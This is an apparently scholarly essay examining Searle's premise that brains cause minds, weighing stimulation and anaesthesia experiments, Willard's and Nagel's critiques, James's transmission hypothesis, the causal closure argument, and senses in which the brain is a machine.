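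Yong (2009), in *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*, reports that stimulating one man's brain gave him a desire to lick his lips. After more stimulation he said: "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?" The current had given him a false belief about what he had just done. All the patients who felt such desires spoke of "will", "desire" or "wanting to" without prompting.

Stimulating the premotor cortex, which is further forward, had the opposite result. The patients moved their mouths and limbs but firmly denied having moved. One of them bent his wrist, fingers and elbow and rotated his forearm, but said no when the surgeons asked whether he had felt anything. This makes the parietal result more convincing, because a patient who was guessing what the surgeons wanted to hear would probably have reported movement here too.

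The parietal results come from at most four of the seven patients, all of whom had brain tumours. *Illusory Sensation of Movement Induced by Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* notes that one patient's tumour was close to the stimulated site and might have caused the cortex to reorganise. In the same study, volunteers felt no movement when magnetic pulses through the skull stimulated a nearby parietal area. This is not a direct failure to replicate the result, because the study stimulated for half a second instead of four, mostly reached a different spot, and tested for a sensation of movement rather than an intention. Still, it would be unwise to rely on the parietal result as heavily as on the result in area MT.

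### Rousing anaesthetised monkeys

The interventions described so far changed what an awake animal or person perceived, wanted or believed. Anaesthetics change whether there is any experience, but they act all over the brain, so it is hard to tell which of their effects is responsible. A more precise test is to leave the drug in place and try to undo its effect at one location.

In *Thalamus Modulates Consciousness via Layer-Specific Control of Cortex*, Redinbaugh, Phillips and colleagues (2020) roused two macaques from anaesthesia by electrically stimulating the central lateral thalamus, which has connections to much of the cortex. They kept each monkey under stable anaesthesia for at least two hours before the stimulation and continued the anaesthetic throughout. While the current was on, the monkeys opened their eyes, blinked, reached with their arms and reacted more to a pinch on the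 toe. When it stopped, they generally became unconscious again.

The researchers scored these signs of arousal in 261 periods of stimulation. Scores were much higher during stimulation than before or after it, with either of two anaesthetics that act on different molecules. The effect weakened as the electrode got further from the centre of the target, and stimulating neighbouring parts of the thalamus worked less well. At the sites that worked, 50 pulses a second reliably roused the monkeys, but 2, 10 and 200 did not. Even at 50 pulses a second, stimulation met the researchers' standard for effective arousal in only 55 of 226 periods, but in many of the others they had placed the electrode away from the best spot.

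Tasserie, Uhrig and colleagues, working in a different laboratory, found that stimulating the central thalamus could switch arousal on and off in anaesthetised monkeys (*Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness*, 2022). Redinbaugh, Afrasiabi and colleagues used stimulation of the thalamus to reduce consciousness (*Thalamic deep brain stimulation paradigm to reduce consciousness*, 2022). Experimenters who can both raise and lower a state have better evidence that they have found a cause of it.

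These monkeys may have been roused without being conscious, since some people with severe brain injuries open their eyes and move but show no sign of awareness. Redinbaugh and colleagues found that stimulation also restored patterns of cortical activity typical of wakefulness. This supports the view that the monkeys were conscious but can't settle the matter, because it relies on the assumption that these patterns go with consciousness. Tasserie and colleagues tested awareness more directly, by measuring how the brain responded to sequences of sounds. However, *A thalamic perspective of (un)consciousness in pharmacological and pathological states in humans* notes that they did not run this test while stimulating their comparison site elsewhere in the thalamus. The evidence that this sort of stimulation restores experience is therefore a little weaker than the strong evidence that it restores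 arousal.

### Patients who follow commands without moving

Outward behaviour can also mislead in the other direction. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes a 23-year-old woman who, five months after an accident, seemed to be awake but unaware. In 2006, Owen and colleagues put her in a scanner and asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. The two tasks activated different areas of her brain, and these were the same areas as in healthy volunteers.

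In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (2024), Bodien and colleagues looked for such hidden responses in a much larger group of 353 adults with brain injuries at six centres. They used functional MRI, electroencephalography (EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp) or both. Of the 241 patients who gave no visible response to spoken commands, 60 (25 per cent) showed a response in their brain activity.

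The scanner or EEG detected a response in only 43 of the 112 patients who could visibly follow commands, so a patient with no detected response may still be aware. Because about two-thirds of the patients in the study had only one of the two tests, the true number of hidden responders could well be higher than 60. But the centres did not choose patients at random, so the proportion of hidden responders may not hold for all such patients.

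This study supports the causal premise less directly than the stimulation experiments do. The researchers changed what they asked the patients to do, without altering their brains, and the brain activity changed with it. In the stimulation experiments, researchers made neurons fire and saw what the person then thought. The study is valuable because it shows that thought can continue when almost all outward signs of it have gone. Following a command to imagine tennis requires a person to understand the command, remember it and keep up the effort. Measuring such a person's mind by behaviour alone would be a mistake, and the same caution applies to an anaesthetised monkey that does not move.

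### What nobody knows about the mechanism

We can know that one thing causes another without knowing how. Surgeons began using ether in the 1840s and could see that it abolished pain long before anyone could explain why. Similarly, the experiments on monkeys, mice and patients mostly show that particular brain activity affects thought. We learn much less from them about how it does so, and least of all about why any experience comes with it.

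The most ambitious attempt so far to test theories of consciousness against each other involved global neuronal workspace theory and integrated information theory. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain makes information about it available to many systems at once, through a network in which the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is important. Supporters call the sudden burst of activity that does this "ignition". According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system affect one another as a whole, and its supporters expect to find the right kind of network mainly towards the back of the cortex.

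The Cogitate Consortium brought supporters of both theories together with researchers who favoured neither. They agreed in advance on the experiment, each theory's predictions and what would count as failure. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan, and *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Both papers list as co-authors Stanislas Dehaene, a leading supporter of the workspace theory, and Giulio Tononi, who devised integrated information theory.

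The 256 participants looked at clearly visible pictures that stayed on the screen for different lengths of time. The researchers measured their brain activity with functional MRI, magnetoencephalography (which detects the brain's magnetic fields) or, in patients who already had them, electrodes inside the skull. The workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex would ignite when a picture appeared and again when it disappeared, because what the person is conscious of changes both times. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as the person saw the picture.

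Neither prediction came true. The prefrontal cortex generally did not ignite when the picture disappeared, and the areas at the back of the brain did not stay synchronised. Some other predictions did better. For example, activity in parts of the visual cortex lasted about as long as the picture did, as integrated information theory had predicted.

*Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out that insensitive equipment does not explain the workspace theory's failure well. The researchers found clear responses elsewhere in the brain when the picture disappeared, and the same prefrontal sites had responded strongly when it appeared. Some other theories made the same prediction about the prefrontal cortex, so the result counts against them too. But the consortium did not declare either theory false. It held that a theory can survive a failed prediction, though weakened, if its supporters can explain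 the failure without simply inventing excuses. Supporters of the workspace theory have since published their own interpretation of the data.

Even if the results had clearly favored one theory, they would not have shown how changing brain activity affects experience, because the participants only looked at pictures and nobody altered their brain activity. In 2026, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues published *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, a plan for testing the same theories in monkeys and mice. Researchers can intervene in animals' brains in ways they could never try on healthy people, though the animals cannot describe what they experience.

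The intervention experiments also leave questions about mechanism open. Redinbaugh and colleagues found that stimulating the centromedian nucleus woke monkeys less effectively than stimulating their target, a neighbouring part of the thalamus. But the centromedian nucleus was one of the main places that Tasserie and colleagues stimulated, and their monkeys woke too. Both laboratories have shown that the thalamus makes a difference, but they have not agreed on which part matters most. Similar questions remain about intentions. Stimulating an area near the front of the brain can produce an urge to move, as parietal stimulation can. The Psychologist reported that the neuroscientist Patrick Haggard, commenting on the 2009 parietal study, said the next question was how the two kinds of urge differ.

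This uncertainty doesn't weaken the evidence that the brain affects the mind. That is part of both theories the consortium tested, and the current changed the monkeys' judgements whichever theory of consciousness is right. But nobody who wanted to build a thinking machine by copying the brain's relevant powers could yet say with confidence which powers to copy.

At most, the experiments support the claim that researchers can control some mental states, specifically and repeatedly, by intervening in the brain. They can shift a judgement of motion in a chosen direction, make someone see a light in a chosen place, and rouse an animal from anaesthesia and let it sink back. They know about these changes partly through what people report and how animals behave, so they can only infer that a monkey or mouse has had an experience. No agreed mechanism explains how neural activity produces experience,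 and the results alone do not rule out the idea that the brain transmits thought rather than producing it.

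## Whether the causal premise is argued for or only asserted

Searle never thought the causal premise needed much defence. In the abstract of his 1980 paper, he assumed as "an empirical fact" that certain brain processes are sufficient for intentionality. In *Can Computers Think?*, a chapter of his 1984 Reith Lectures, he shortened the premise to "brains cause minds" and called it "just a fact about how the world works". In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he wrote that "we know for a fact that this occurs in human brains", and in 1998 he was still writing that "we know as a matter of fact that brain processes cause consciousness".

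He was less consistent about how we know it. In the 1992 book he said that the solution to the mind-body problem had been available to any educated person for about a century, since serious work on the brain began. That makes the premise a scientific discovery. In the 1998 article he said that we know it independently of any philosophical or scientific argument. The book is more plausible. People can't tell by introspection which organ they think with. Even Aristotle, who knew a great deal about animals, believed that sensation was centred in the heart. People had to learn the brain's role from wounds, strokes and experiments.

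Searle had a good reason not to dwell on the causal premise, since his opponents accepted it. He told his radio audience that even most of the hardcore enthusiasts for artificial intelligence agreed that, as a matter of biology, brain processes cause mental states. The argument in *Can Computers Think?* has four premises, and the three about programs, symbols and meaning are enough for his main conclusion, that no program by itself can give a system a mind. He needed the causal premise only for two further conclusions, that brains do not cause minds just by running a program, and that anything else that causes minds must have powers at least equal to the brain's. So a person who believes in an immaterial soul can reject the causal premise and still accept Searle's case against thinking programs.

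The argument for thinking machines depends much more heavily on the causal premise, because (5) has no support without it. The argument also has to persuade people who do not already agree that the brain produces thought.

### Willard's charge

In *Non-Reductive and Non-Eliminative Physicalism?*, the philosopher Dallas Willard examined the passage of *The Rediscovery of the Mind* in which Searle introduces the premise. Searle begins with the atomic theory of matter, and says one of its main lessons is that the behaviour of little things explains many features of big things. He gives the example of a pot of water boiling on a stove. We can say the water is boiling because somebody put the pot there and lit the flame, which Searle calls a "left/right" explanation because it explains one large-scale event by an earlier one. He calls it a "bottom/up" explanation if we instead say that the burning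 gas has made the water molecules move so fast that the pressure they exert overcomes the pressure of the air above.

Willard accepted all this and asked how Searle gets from there to the claim that small-scale processes in the brain cause the mind. "He provides us with no transition", Willard wrote. Searle simply says that we know it happens.

If the passage is meant as a deduction, Willard is clearly right. It doesn't follow from little things explaining *many* features of big things that they explain any particular feature. Even if they explained every feature of every big thing, this would cover consciousness only if consciousness were a feature of some big physical thing, which is part of what Searle wants to establish. The passage works better as an induction. Bottom-up explanation has succeeded so often that we should expect it to succeed again. But this induction is only as strong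 as the resemblance between consciousness and the features already explained, which Willard thought was poor.

Willard also objected to how Searle admitted ignorance. Searle said that we do not know "the details" of how brains cause consciousness, and two pages later that we are very far from an adequate theory of its neurophysiology. Willard argued that Searle was assuming both times that brains do cause consciousness and that only the explanation is incomplete. He even suspected that the phrase "the neurophysiology of consciousness" might be a contradiction in terms. That is too harsh, because the phrase can simply mean the study of the neural conditions that consciousness depends on, which dualists can and do take part in.

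People who don't share Willard's sympathy for dualism can also think that Searle was asserting rather than arguing. Paul Churchland, a thoroughgoing materialist, used the words "bold assertion" in the London Review of Books for Searle's claim that mental phenomena are entirely natural and caused by brain activity.

Elsewhere Searle offered a little more support for the premise. He traced the pathway of pain, described how angiotensin II produces thirst, and pointed out that people can feel pain in a limb they have lost. In his 1980 reply to commentators on *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, he admitted that he did not know how the brain produces mental phenomena and that apparently nobody else did either. But he thought it was fairly evident that the brain does produce them, and gave the example of seeing a tree. Light from the tree strikes his eyes, a series of neurons fires, and he has a visual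 experience. He could hallucinate exactly the same experience with no tree there, if events in his brain were sufficient to produce it.

The example shows that the tree is not needed for the experience, but not that brain activity is enough, because Searle wrote that into his description of the hallucination. In the same set of replies, he listed the causal premise among the things he took as true and asked whether the philosopher Richard Rorty, one of the commentators, would like evidence for it. He then moved on without giving any.

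### The comparison with water

Searle relied most on a comparison with liquidity. He said that consciousness is a feature of the brain as liquidity is a feature of a body of water, and nobody finds liquidity mysterious. If the comparison only illustrates what Searle means, it isn't evidence for the premise. But it gives us some reason to expect that consciousness arises from neurons as liquidity arises from molecules if the two are alike in the relevant ways. Willard listed four differences between them.

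Willard began by noting that physicists can explain in some detail how molecules make water solid, liquid or boiling. For the brain, he wrote, "there is just no story at all", and at best we have crude correlations. The claim about correlations is out of date, or was never quite fair. Researchers can shift a monkey's judgement or make a subject see a spot of light by changing the activity of chosen neurons, which is more than a correlation. But he was right that no one has explained how such activity produces experience. The missing explanation weakens the comparison with water but is not evidence against the premise.

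Willard next argued that molecules at least behave in a way suited to producing liquidity, whereas nothing about the activity of brain cells would lead anyone to expect moods, meanings or a point of view. Thomas Nagel made the same point more carefully in his 1993 review of Searle's book for The New York Review of Books. He called the relation between molecules and liquidity "transparent". Once we know that the molecules are rolling around on one another, we can see that the water has to be liquid. Nagel did not expect the relation between neurons and consciousness to become clear in this way, however much more we learn about the physiology.

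He explained the difference by what physicists had set aside when they found that heat is the motion of molecules. They were explaining heat as a property of hot objects, and treated the way heat feels as an effect of those objects on people. This method succeeded with heat, light and water because it left the feeling out, so it can't simply be applied again to explain the feeling itself.

Searle had two replies. According to Nagel, he argued in the book that the difference comes from the limits of our imagination. We picture both the molecules and the liquid from the outside, so we can see how one gives rise to the other, but we can only imagine an experience from the inside. In the 1998 article, Searle was more hopeful. He compared the puzzle to trying to understand electromagnetism using only Newton's mechanics, or life using only nineteenth-century chemistry. We understand the heart well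 enough to see that blood must flow when it contracts, and he guessed that a general theory of the brain would give us the same sense that consciousness must follow.

These replies do not fit together very well. If we find consciousness mysterious because of how we have to imagine it, a better theory of the brain might not remove the mystery. Searle's evidence that such feelings change over time is also weak. He said that Descartes and his followers found it mysterious that a blow to the body should cause a sensation in the soul, while we see nothing odd in the agony of a man whose foot is caught in a punch press. But we may just be used to injuries hurting, without understanding why they must.

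Nagel accepted the causal premise but disputed the rest of Searle's theory. He thought it "empirically evident" that states of consciousness are the necessary consequences of neuronal activity. However, he doubted that we understand what it means to call them states of the brain, and he saw no justification for calling them physical if, as Searle also held, they exist only from somebody's point of view.

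Willard's third difference is in how we find out. Anyone can see that water is boiling without knowing that molecules exist, but nobody perceives thoughts in a brain. We do not feel them there, and a surgeon who looks inside the skull has to ask the patient what he is experiencing. Willard concluded that theory is our only reason for saying that the brain is what has experiences.

This objection works better against the claim that experiences are *features* of the brain than against the claim that the brain *causes* them. When a surgeon switches on a current and a patient reports a blue-purple colour, the surgeon knows about the current from the equipment and about the colour from the patient. Neither has to assume that the colour is in the brain. Scientists also often learn what an organ does without perceiving it at work. For example, nobody can see that a pancreas controls blood sugar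 by looking at it, but animals become diabetic when they lose theirs.

The last of the four differences concerns what thoughts do. Searle wanted mental states to govern behaviour, and Willard thought they could do so only by making the brain's cells behave in certain ways. The liquidity of water does not seem to act on the water's molecules in this way. Caplan similarly objected that, on Searle's account of action, an intention to raise one's arm can occur only if neurons first cause it, so the mind is always an effect of the neurons and can never make them do anything.

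Searle could answer that large-scale features do have effects, as a hammer's solidity does, and that a wheel rolling downhill carries its molecules round with it. But the forces from neighbouring molecules can explain each molecule's path, so it is disputable whether the rolling adds anything. In any case, this difference concerns the effects of thought, while the causal premise is about its causes. Someone who believed that thoughts have no effects could still believe that the brain produces them.

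Together, Willard's points show that the comparison with water is a poor argument for the premise, since the two cases differ most on what the comparison was meant to make less puzzling. Searle therefore needs some other argument, but the premise is no less likely to be true than it was before he made the comparison.

### Eccles's rival view

A critic can also offer a rival account of what the brain does. John Eccles, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on how neurons communicate, did this with the philosopher Karl Popper. Closer To Truth's *Popper and Eccles's Interactionist Dualism* describes their view that consciousness is not physical, but that it and the brain act on each other. Eccles held that a "self-conscious mind" selects, interprets and unifies activity in certain parts of the cortex, which he called the "liaison brain".

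Interactionists deny the causal premise as Searle stated it in 1980. They agree that the brain contributes a great deal to thought, but not that brain processes are sufficient for it, because the mind must also contribute. If so, an exact copy of a brain might lack a mind and therefore be unable to think.

Eccles commented on Searle's paper in *A dualist-interactionist perspective* (1980). Replying in the same issue, Searle agreed that he had never tried to refute Eccles's kind of dualism. He said his target was the idea that running the right program is enough for a mind, and that the paper dealt with the relation between mind and brain only incidentally. He called his own position a sort of monist interactionism, and was pleased that he and Eccles agreed about computers. In a later letter to The New York Review of Books, Searle's opponents remarked that several dualists, including Eccles,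 had sided with him.

So Searle conceded that the 1980 paper contains no argument against a serious rival to the causal premise. He later published an article claiming to refute dualism, and the physicist Henry Stapp answered it in *Searle's Dualism Revisited*. But somebody who wants to use the premise to show that machines can think doesn't have to rely on Searle, because at least two arguments might support it.

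### Does the brain produce thought or transmit it?

One argument for the causal premise starts from the experiments. Damage to the brain removes abilities, electric currents produce experiences and urges, and drugs abolish consciousness. We should accept the hypothesis that best explains these results, and the obvious candidate is that the brain produces thought. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. It does not require anyone to observe a thought in a brain. *"What is mind?"—no matter*, a review of Popper and Eccles's book in The New York Review of Books, calls the evidence that the brain does our thinking circumstantial and indirect, but "too persuasive to be dismissed".

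The American psychologist and philosopher William James found a gap in this reasoning long before most of the experiments were done. In his lecture *Human Immortality* (1898), he accepted that thought is a function of the brain, but pointed out that there are different kinds of function. A kettle produces steam. Coloured glass determines the colour of the light that shines through it without producing the light, and the keys of an organ let air into the pipes without making the air. If the brain is like the glass, thought comes from somewhere else and the brain shapes it as it passes through. Brain damage would then alter or stop a person's thinking, just as it would if the brain produced thought. James wanted to show that the dependence of thought on the brain does not rule out life after death.

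We can compare the two hypotheses by asking what each predicts for a particular case, such as the monkey that lost part of area MT on one side of its brain. For about a week it was worse at judging motion in one half of its visual field, but no worse at judging stripes.

Researchers already knew from recordings that neurons in MT respond to the direction of motion, and that those on each side of the brain respond to one half of the visual field. If the brain produces the animal's judgements, and these cells supply the information about direction, then destroying the cells on one side should impair judgements of direction in the corresponding half of the field and leave other judgements intact, which is what happened. The bare claim that the brain produces thought doesn't predict this result.

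The same recordings give the transmission hypothesis little support unless its defender adds several assumptions. He has to say that the perception of motion reaches the monkey through a different channel from the one for stationary stripes, and that the channel for each half of the visual field runs through MT on the opposite side of the brain. To account for the recovery, he has to add that other tissue can take over the job within days. Nothing about transmission itself would lead anyone to expect these arrangements. He would also have to explain why a brain that only lets perceptions through should contain so many cells that compute the direction of motion.

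With these additions, the transmission hypothesis predicts exactly what the production hypothesis predicts. Probability theory shows what this does to the comparison. If E is the result of the experiment, then

P(production | E) / P(transmission | E) = [P(production) / P(transmission)] × [P(E | production) / P(E | transmission)]

The ratio on the left is how much more probable production is than transmission once we know the result. The first ratio on the right is how much more probable it was beforehand, and the last compares how probable the result was under each hypothesis. If the result was equally probable under both, the last ratio is 1 and the experiment favours neither. But each assumption added to the transmission hypothesis could be false, so adding it lowers the hypothesis's prior probability. The production hypothesis needs details too, but we get those from what we know about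 the cells. The transmission hypothesis needs all of the same details, plus an unknown source and some link between the source and the cells.

The transmission view has more trouble explaining experiments in which a current seems to create a thought. One of Desmurget's patients came to believe that he had moved his mouth and talked, though he had done neither. A radio can distort or lose a programme, but if a technician feeds a signal into the set and a voice comes out that no station has broadcast, the voice did not come from a station. A defender of the transmission view would have to say that the patient's false belief already existed at the source and that the current only let it through. It is easier to suppose that the current and the man's brain produced the belief together. If the brain can produce that belief, there is little reason to think that it needs an outside source for ordinary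 ones.

James's supporters can concede this and keep part of their view. They can say that the brain itself tells left from right, remembers and forms beliefs, and that only the accompanying awareness comes from elsewhere. On this version, the brain is like a stained-glass window, which contains the whole picture but is dark until light comes through. A lesion removes part of the picture, and an anaesthetic blocks the light.

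No experiment described so far rules out the transmission hypothesis, because it predicts the same reports and behaviour as the view that the brain produces awareness. The main objection is that we have no independent evidence of awareness outside the brain, whereas we can walk round to the other side of a window and see the sun. James thought that reported premonitions and apparitions would make more sense if transmission were true, but no such report has become accepted evidence. He could reply that if nobody has any idea how neurons could produce awareness, the production hypothesis doesn't explain it very well either. Willard's first two differences between brains and water support James on this point.

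The strength of the inference therefore depends on what "thinking" means. The inference is very strong if thinking means intelligent performance, and nearly as strong if it means the content of what people perceive and believe. If thinking means having any experience at all, the inference depends much more on a preference for simple hypotheses. That preference is reasonable, and scientists rely on it all the time, but it isn't a result that counts against the alternative.

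Interactionism does worse than the stained-glass version of transmission because it is a stronger claim. If the mind used the brain as an instrument, brain damage should hinder the mind's actions but not its inner life, just as a violinist with broken strings can still hear the tune in her head. But people who have been under a general anaesthetic do not usually report that they kept thinking but could not move. The interactionist can reply that they did keep thinking but their brains stored no memory of it, or that the mind needs an active brain to be conscious at all. The first reply is hard to test. The second is close to the view that the brain sustains consciousness, though it still leaves the mind some role of its own.

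### The causal closure argument

The other argument makes no use of lesions or currents. It is about the effects that thoughts have on the physical world, and has three premises and a conclusion:

- Mental events have physical effects.
- Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
- The physical effects of mental events are not regularly caused twice over.
- So mental events are physical.

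Suppose a woman wants a drink and reaches for a glass. Her desire seems to be a cause of her arm's movement. But her arm moved because muscles contracted, the muscles contracted because motor neurons fired, and the neurons fired because of earlier activity in her brain. If this chain of physical causes is enough to produce the movement, and the desire is not part of it, then the movement has two sets of causes, either of which would have been enough. It would be strange if this happened every time anyone did anything. The simplest way to avoid this is to say that the desire is part of the physical chain.

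Putting a non-physical desire at the beginning, to set off the first neuron, doesn't help. That neuron's firing is also a physical effect, so by the second premise it already has a sufficient physical cause.

#### Do mental events have physical effects?

Epiphenomenalists hold that brain activity causes thoughts and feelings, but that thoughts and feelings have no effect on the brain or body. On this view, the chain of causes from neurons to muscles is complete, so no movement has both a physical and a separate mental cause.

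According to Closer To Truth, Popper used evolution to argue against epiphenomenalism: natural selection could not have favoured consciousness unless consciousness affected behaviour. This is not decisive, because selection can preserve a useless feature if it comes with a useful one. For example, the sound of the heart does not help to circulate blood, but the beating that produces it does. A stronger objection is that epiphenomenalism has absurd implications for what people say about their own minds. If pain has no effects, a patient who tells a doctor that her tooth hurts does not say so because it hurts.

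Epiphenomenalists fully accept the causal premise. So if they are right, the closure argument fails but the brain still produces thought.

#### Does every physical effect have a sufficient physical cause?

The causal premise is that the physical world is causally closed, and interactionists reject it. Popper and Eccles hold that a non-physical mind intervenes in some events in the liaison brain.

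Willard objected to the kind of appeal to science that people often make in support of the closure argument, though he did not discuss that argument by name. Searle had written that, according to atomic theory, the universe consists entirely of particles. Willard asked which physicist had established this and which textbook contained it. He argued that physics, chemistry and biology are about particular kinds of thing, and that none of them covers the whole of what exists. Closure goes beyond the textbooks in a similar way. They describe what electrons do under various forces, and closure adds the claim that only physical forces ever act on an electron.

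The support for causal closure has to be inductive. Physiologists have studied nerve cells for well over a century and have explained in physical terms how ions cross the membrane, how an impulse travels and how transmitters cross the synapse. They have not found neurons that fire when, given the physical conditions, they should not. But nobody has followed a whole human action through every cell involved, so the induction extends from well-studied parts to a whole that nobody has studied in that detail.

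Willard's own argument also gives some support to closure. He complained that Searle never explained how a mental state that does not consist of mass or motion could transmit energy to things that do. Eccles faces this problem as much as Searle does.

Some dualists see an opening in quantum mechanics. On the usual reading, the state of the world before a radioactive atom decays fixes only the chance that it will decay in the next minute, so the decay has no *sufficient* physical cause. But one can restate closure to allow for this. Let H be the complete physical history up to a certain time, E a physical event that might follow, and M a non-physical mental event. The restated principle is that

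P(E | H and M) = P(E | H)

so that once we take the physical history into account, the mental event makes no difference to the chances. An interactionist has to deny this for some events in the brain. If he is right, neurons in living people should sometimes fire more or less often than their physical circumstances would lead us to expect. Such an effect might be tiny and very difficult to measure, but nobody has yet shown that it exists.

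#### Could the effects have two causes?

When two members of a firing squad hit the prisoner at the same moment, the death has two sufficient causes. This is a coincidence, and it would be incredible if it happened with every human action. A naturalistic dualist can answer that if a law of nature attaches a desire to a certain kind of brain activity, it is no coincidence that the two always occur together, and both can count as causes of the movement. But the desire then seems to contribute nothing, since the brain activity would have been enough.

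Many physicalists also think that an effect can have two causes that do not compete. A hammer drives in a nail, and so do its molecules, but they do not compete because the hammer is made up of the molecules. In the same way, a desire might be made up of neural activity without being identical to it. The argument's conclusion is therefore best read as the claim that mental events either are physical events or consist of them.

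#### Why the conclusion is not the causal premise

Even if all three premises are true, what they establish is physicalism about mental events, and the causal premise is a different claim.

Someone can accept the causal premise and reject physicalism, as Caplan, Chalmers and the epiphenomenalists do.

A physicalist can also reject the causal premise, because the closure argument doesn't depend on any facts about the brain. Everything in it would still be true if people thought with their hearts, or if thought consisted of events spread over the whole body and its surroundings. To get from "thoughts are physical events" to "processes in the brain produce thoughts", we have to find out which physical events thoughts are, and for that we again need the evidence from lesions, currents and anaesthetics.

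The two arguments are therefore more useful together. The experiments show which part of the body makes the difference, but awareness could still come from a non-physical source. The closure argument, if it is sound, rules that out by showing that awareness is a physical event, provided that awareness has physical effects, such as people talking about it. Someone who accepts both arguments has a real argument for the causal premise, but also has to defend closure, which is a much more ambitious claim than anything the experiments show.

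### What the critics have established

Willard was right that Searle gave no argument in the passage he examined. Elsewhere Searle cited the pain pathway, angiotensin and phantom limbs, which are evidence of a kind. But he never used them to argue against anyone who thought the brain might transmit thought or serve as its instrument, and he admitted this to Eccles in 1980.

Searle failed to make a case for the causal premise, but none of the critics has shown that no good argument for it exists. Willard came closest when he said that only theory places the mind in the brain and that this "hardly amounts to evidence". The objection is weak because the theory rests on experiments that Searle hardly mentioned and Willard dismissed as crude correlations, and it explains their results with fewer assumptions than its rivals need.

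Willard concluded only that Searle had failed to prove his view, and did not claim to have shown that the causal premise is false. Nagel thought it certain that consciousness arises from the activity of neurons, though he could not conceive how. Of these critics, only Eccles believed that the brain was not enough, and his theory requires events in the cortex that physical causes do not fully account for. Until somebody finds such events, the causal premise is better supported than Eccles's interactionism. The version of James's view that keeps only awareness outside the brain is harder to dismiss, because it predicts nothing that an experimenter could look for.

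## In what sense a brain is a machine

The word "machine" has at least three senses. Searle defined a machine as a physical system capable of performing certain functions. A machine can also be a mechanism, which is a set of parts whose organised activities produce some result, or a device that somebody designed for a purpose. Almost nobody would deny that the brain is a machine in Searle's sense, and there is good evidence that it is a mechanism. But philosophers and biologists disagree about whether anything alive is much like a designed device.

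### Searle's broad sense

Searle didn't say what counts as a function. If performing a function just means doing something, then a river is a machine because it carries mud, a star is a machine because it shines, and "machine" means little more than "physical thing". If a function has to be useful to somebody or something, a star probably isn't a machine, but a brain still is because it keeps an animal breathing. On either definition, the brain counts as a machine regardless of whether it produces thought.

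In his interview with Almond, Searle added that brains are machines because we describe their operations, like those of other machines, in terms of transfers of energy. He thought computation was different, an abstract mathematical process that people have found ways to carry out on machines. He said the computer's problem is that it is "not enough of a machine" to think, rather than too much of one. He accepted that the computer you buy in a shop is a machine, but his point was that nobody describes its physical processes by saying which program it runs. The remark about energy hardly narrows his definition of a machine, though, because rivers and stars transfer energy too.

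In his 1980 paper, Searle concluded that *only* machines can think, which is a stronger claim than (3). The philosopher Grover Maxwell, who admired the paper, noted that the argument for this claim seemed to have two unstated premises: that intentional states are always causally produced, and that any causal network with enough organisation and completeness is a machine. He accepted both for the sake of discussion.

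The assumption that intentional states always have causes is much stronger than the causal premise. Experiments on monkeys and patients can show that brains cause thoughts in animals like us, but they can't show that a thinker with uncaused thoughts is impossible. Some people have believed that God is such a thinker. Since (3) requires only one example of a thinking machine, it doesn't need this assumption.

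The assumption about networks does affect (3), because it serves as a definition of "machine". It is even broader than Searle's definition, since it leaves out the word "physical". Maxwell thought a machine consisted entirely of events and the causal links between them, and he believed that some of the events in a brain simply are mental events. He wondered whether his own view, understood this way, really differed from interactionism.

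That is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to use (3) against dualism. Suppose Eccles was right that a non-physical mind and the brain act on each other. Together they would form an organised causal network, which is a machine by Maxwell's standard. "Some machine thinks" would then be true even if nothing could think without a soul. So (3) conflicts with Eccles's view only if "machine" means something physical.

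### The brain as a mechanism

Philosophers of biology have developed a more demanding notion. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. The entities are things like molecules and cells, and the activities are what they do, such as binding, turning or repelling.

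One example is the synapse, where one neuron releases a neurotransmitter that binds to receptors on the next. This depolarises the second neuron, which means that its inside becomes less negative.

The release depends on a smaller mechanism at the end of the first neuron's axon. The membrane there contains protein channels, each with a corkscrew-shaped part that carries evenly spaced positive charges. When a nerve impulse arrives, the change in voltage repels these charges, and the corkscrew turns and opens a pore. Hairpin-shaped parts of the protein then move into the pore, where the arrangement of their charges makes the channel selective for sodium. Sodium flows in and depolarises the end of the axon.

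Every step in this sequence depends on the shape, charge and position of the parts. A corkscrew without charges would not turn, and neither would a heap of the same atoms. Mechanisms also contain other mechanisms. The channel is part of the mechanism of depolarisation, which is part of the mechanism of transmission between neurons, which is part of most larger mechanisms in the nervous system.

The brain contains many mechanisms, but whether the whole brain is one depends on what it is supposed to be a mechanism *of*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) explains that every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon, and the phenomenon determines what belongs to the mechanism. The brain's mechanism for controlling breathing does not help to establish (3), because that requires the brain to be a mechanism of thought. Anyone who says it is one has already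 accepted the causal premise, so in this sense (2) is not independent of (1).

How much we know about the mechanism of thought depends on what "thinking" means. Machamer and colleagues write a mechanism as A → B → C, where each arrow stands for some activity. If scientists can't say what activity an arrow stands for, their explanation has a gap. When a monkey judges the motion of dots on a screen, researchers can identify some of the activities that lead from the dots to the animal's choice. But nobody can say what activity leads from the firing of neurons to pain.

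A mechanism may exist even if our description of it has a gap. However, Chalmers and other naturalistic dualists might say that the gap between neural firing and pain will never close, because a fundamental law of nature connects the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a fundamental law, by definition, has no mechanism behind it. On this view, the brain's firing and the behaviour it produces would be mechanical, but the last step, from firing to experience, would not be mechanical in any sense.

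Not all mechanisms are machines, according to the same entry. Machines are things people have made, with each part added to perform a function. A stopped clock is still a machine, but a mechanism is always doing something. A car is one machine with separate mechanisms for braking, propulsion and playing music.

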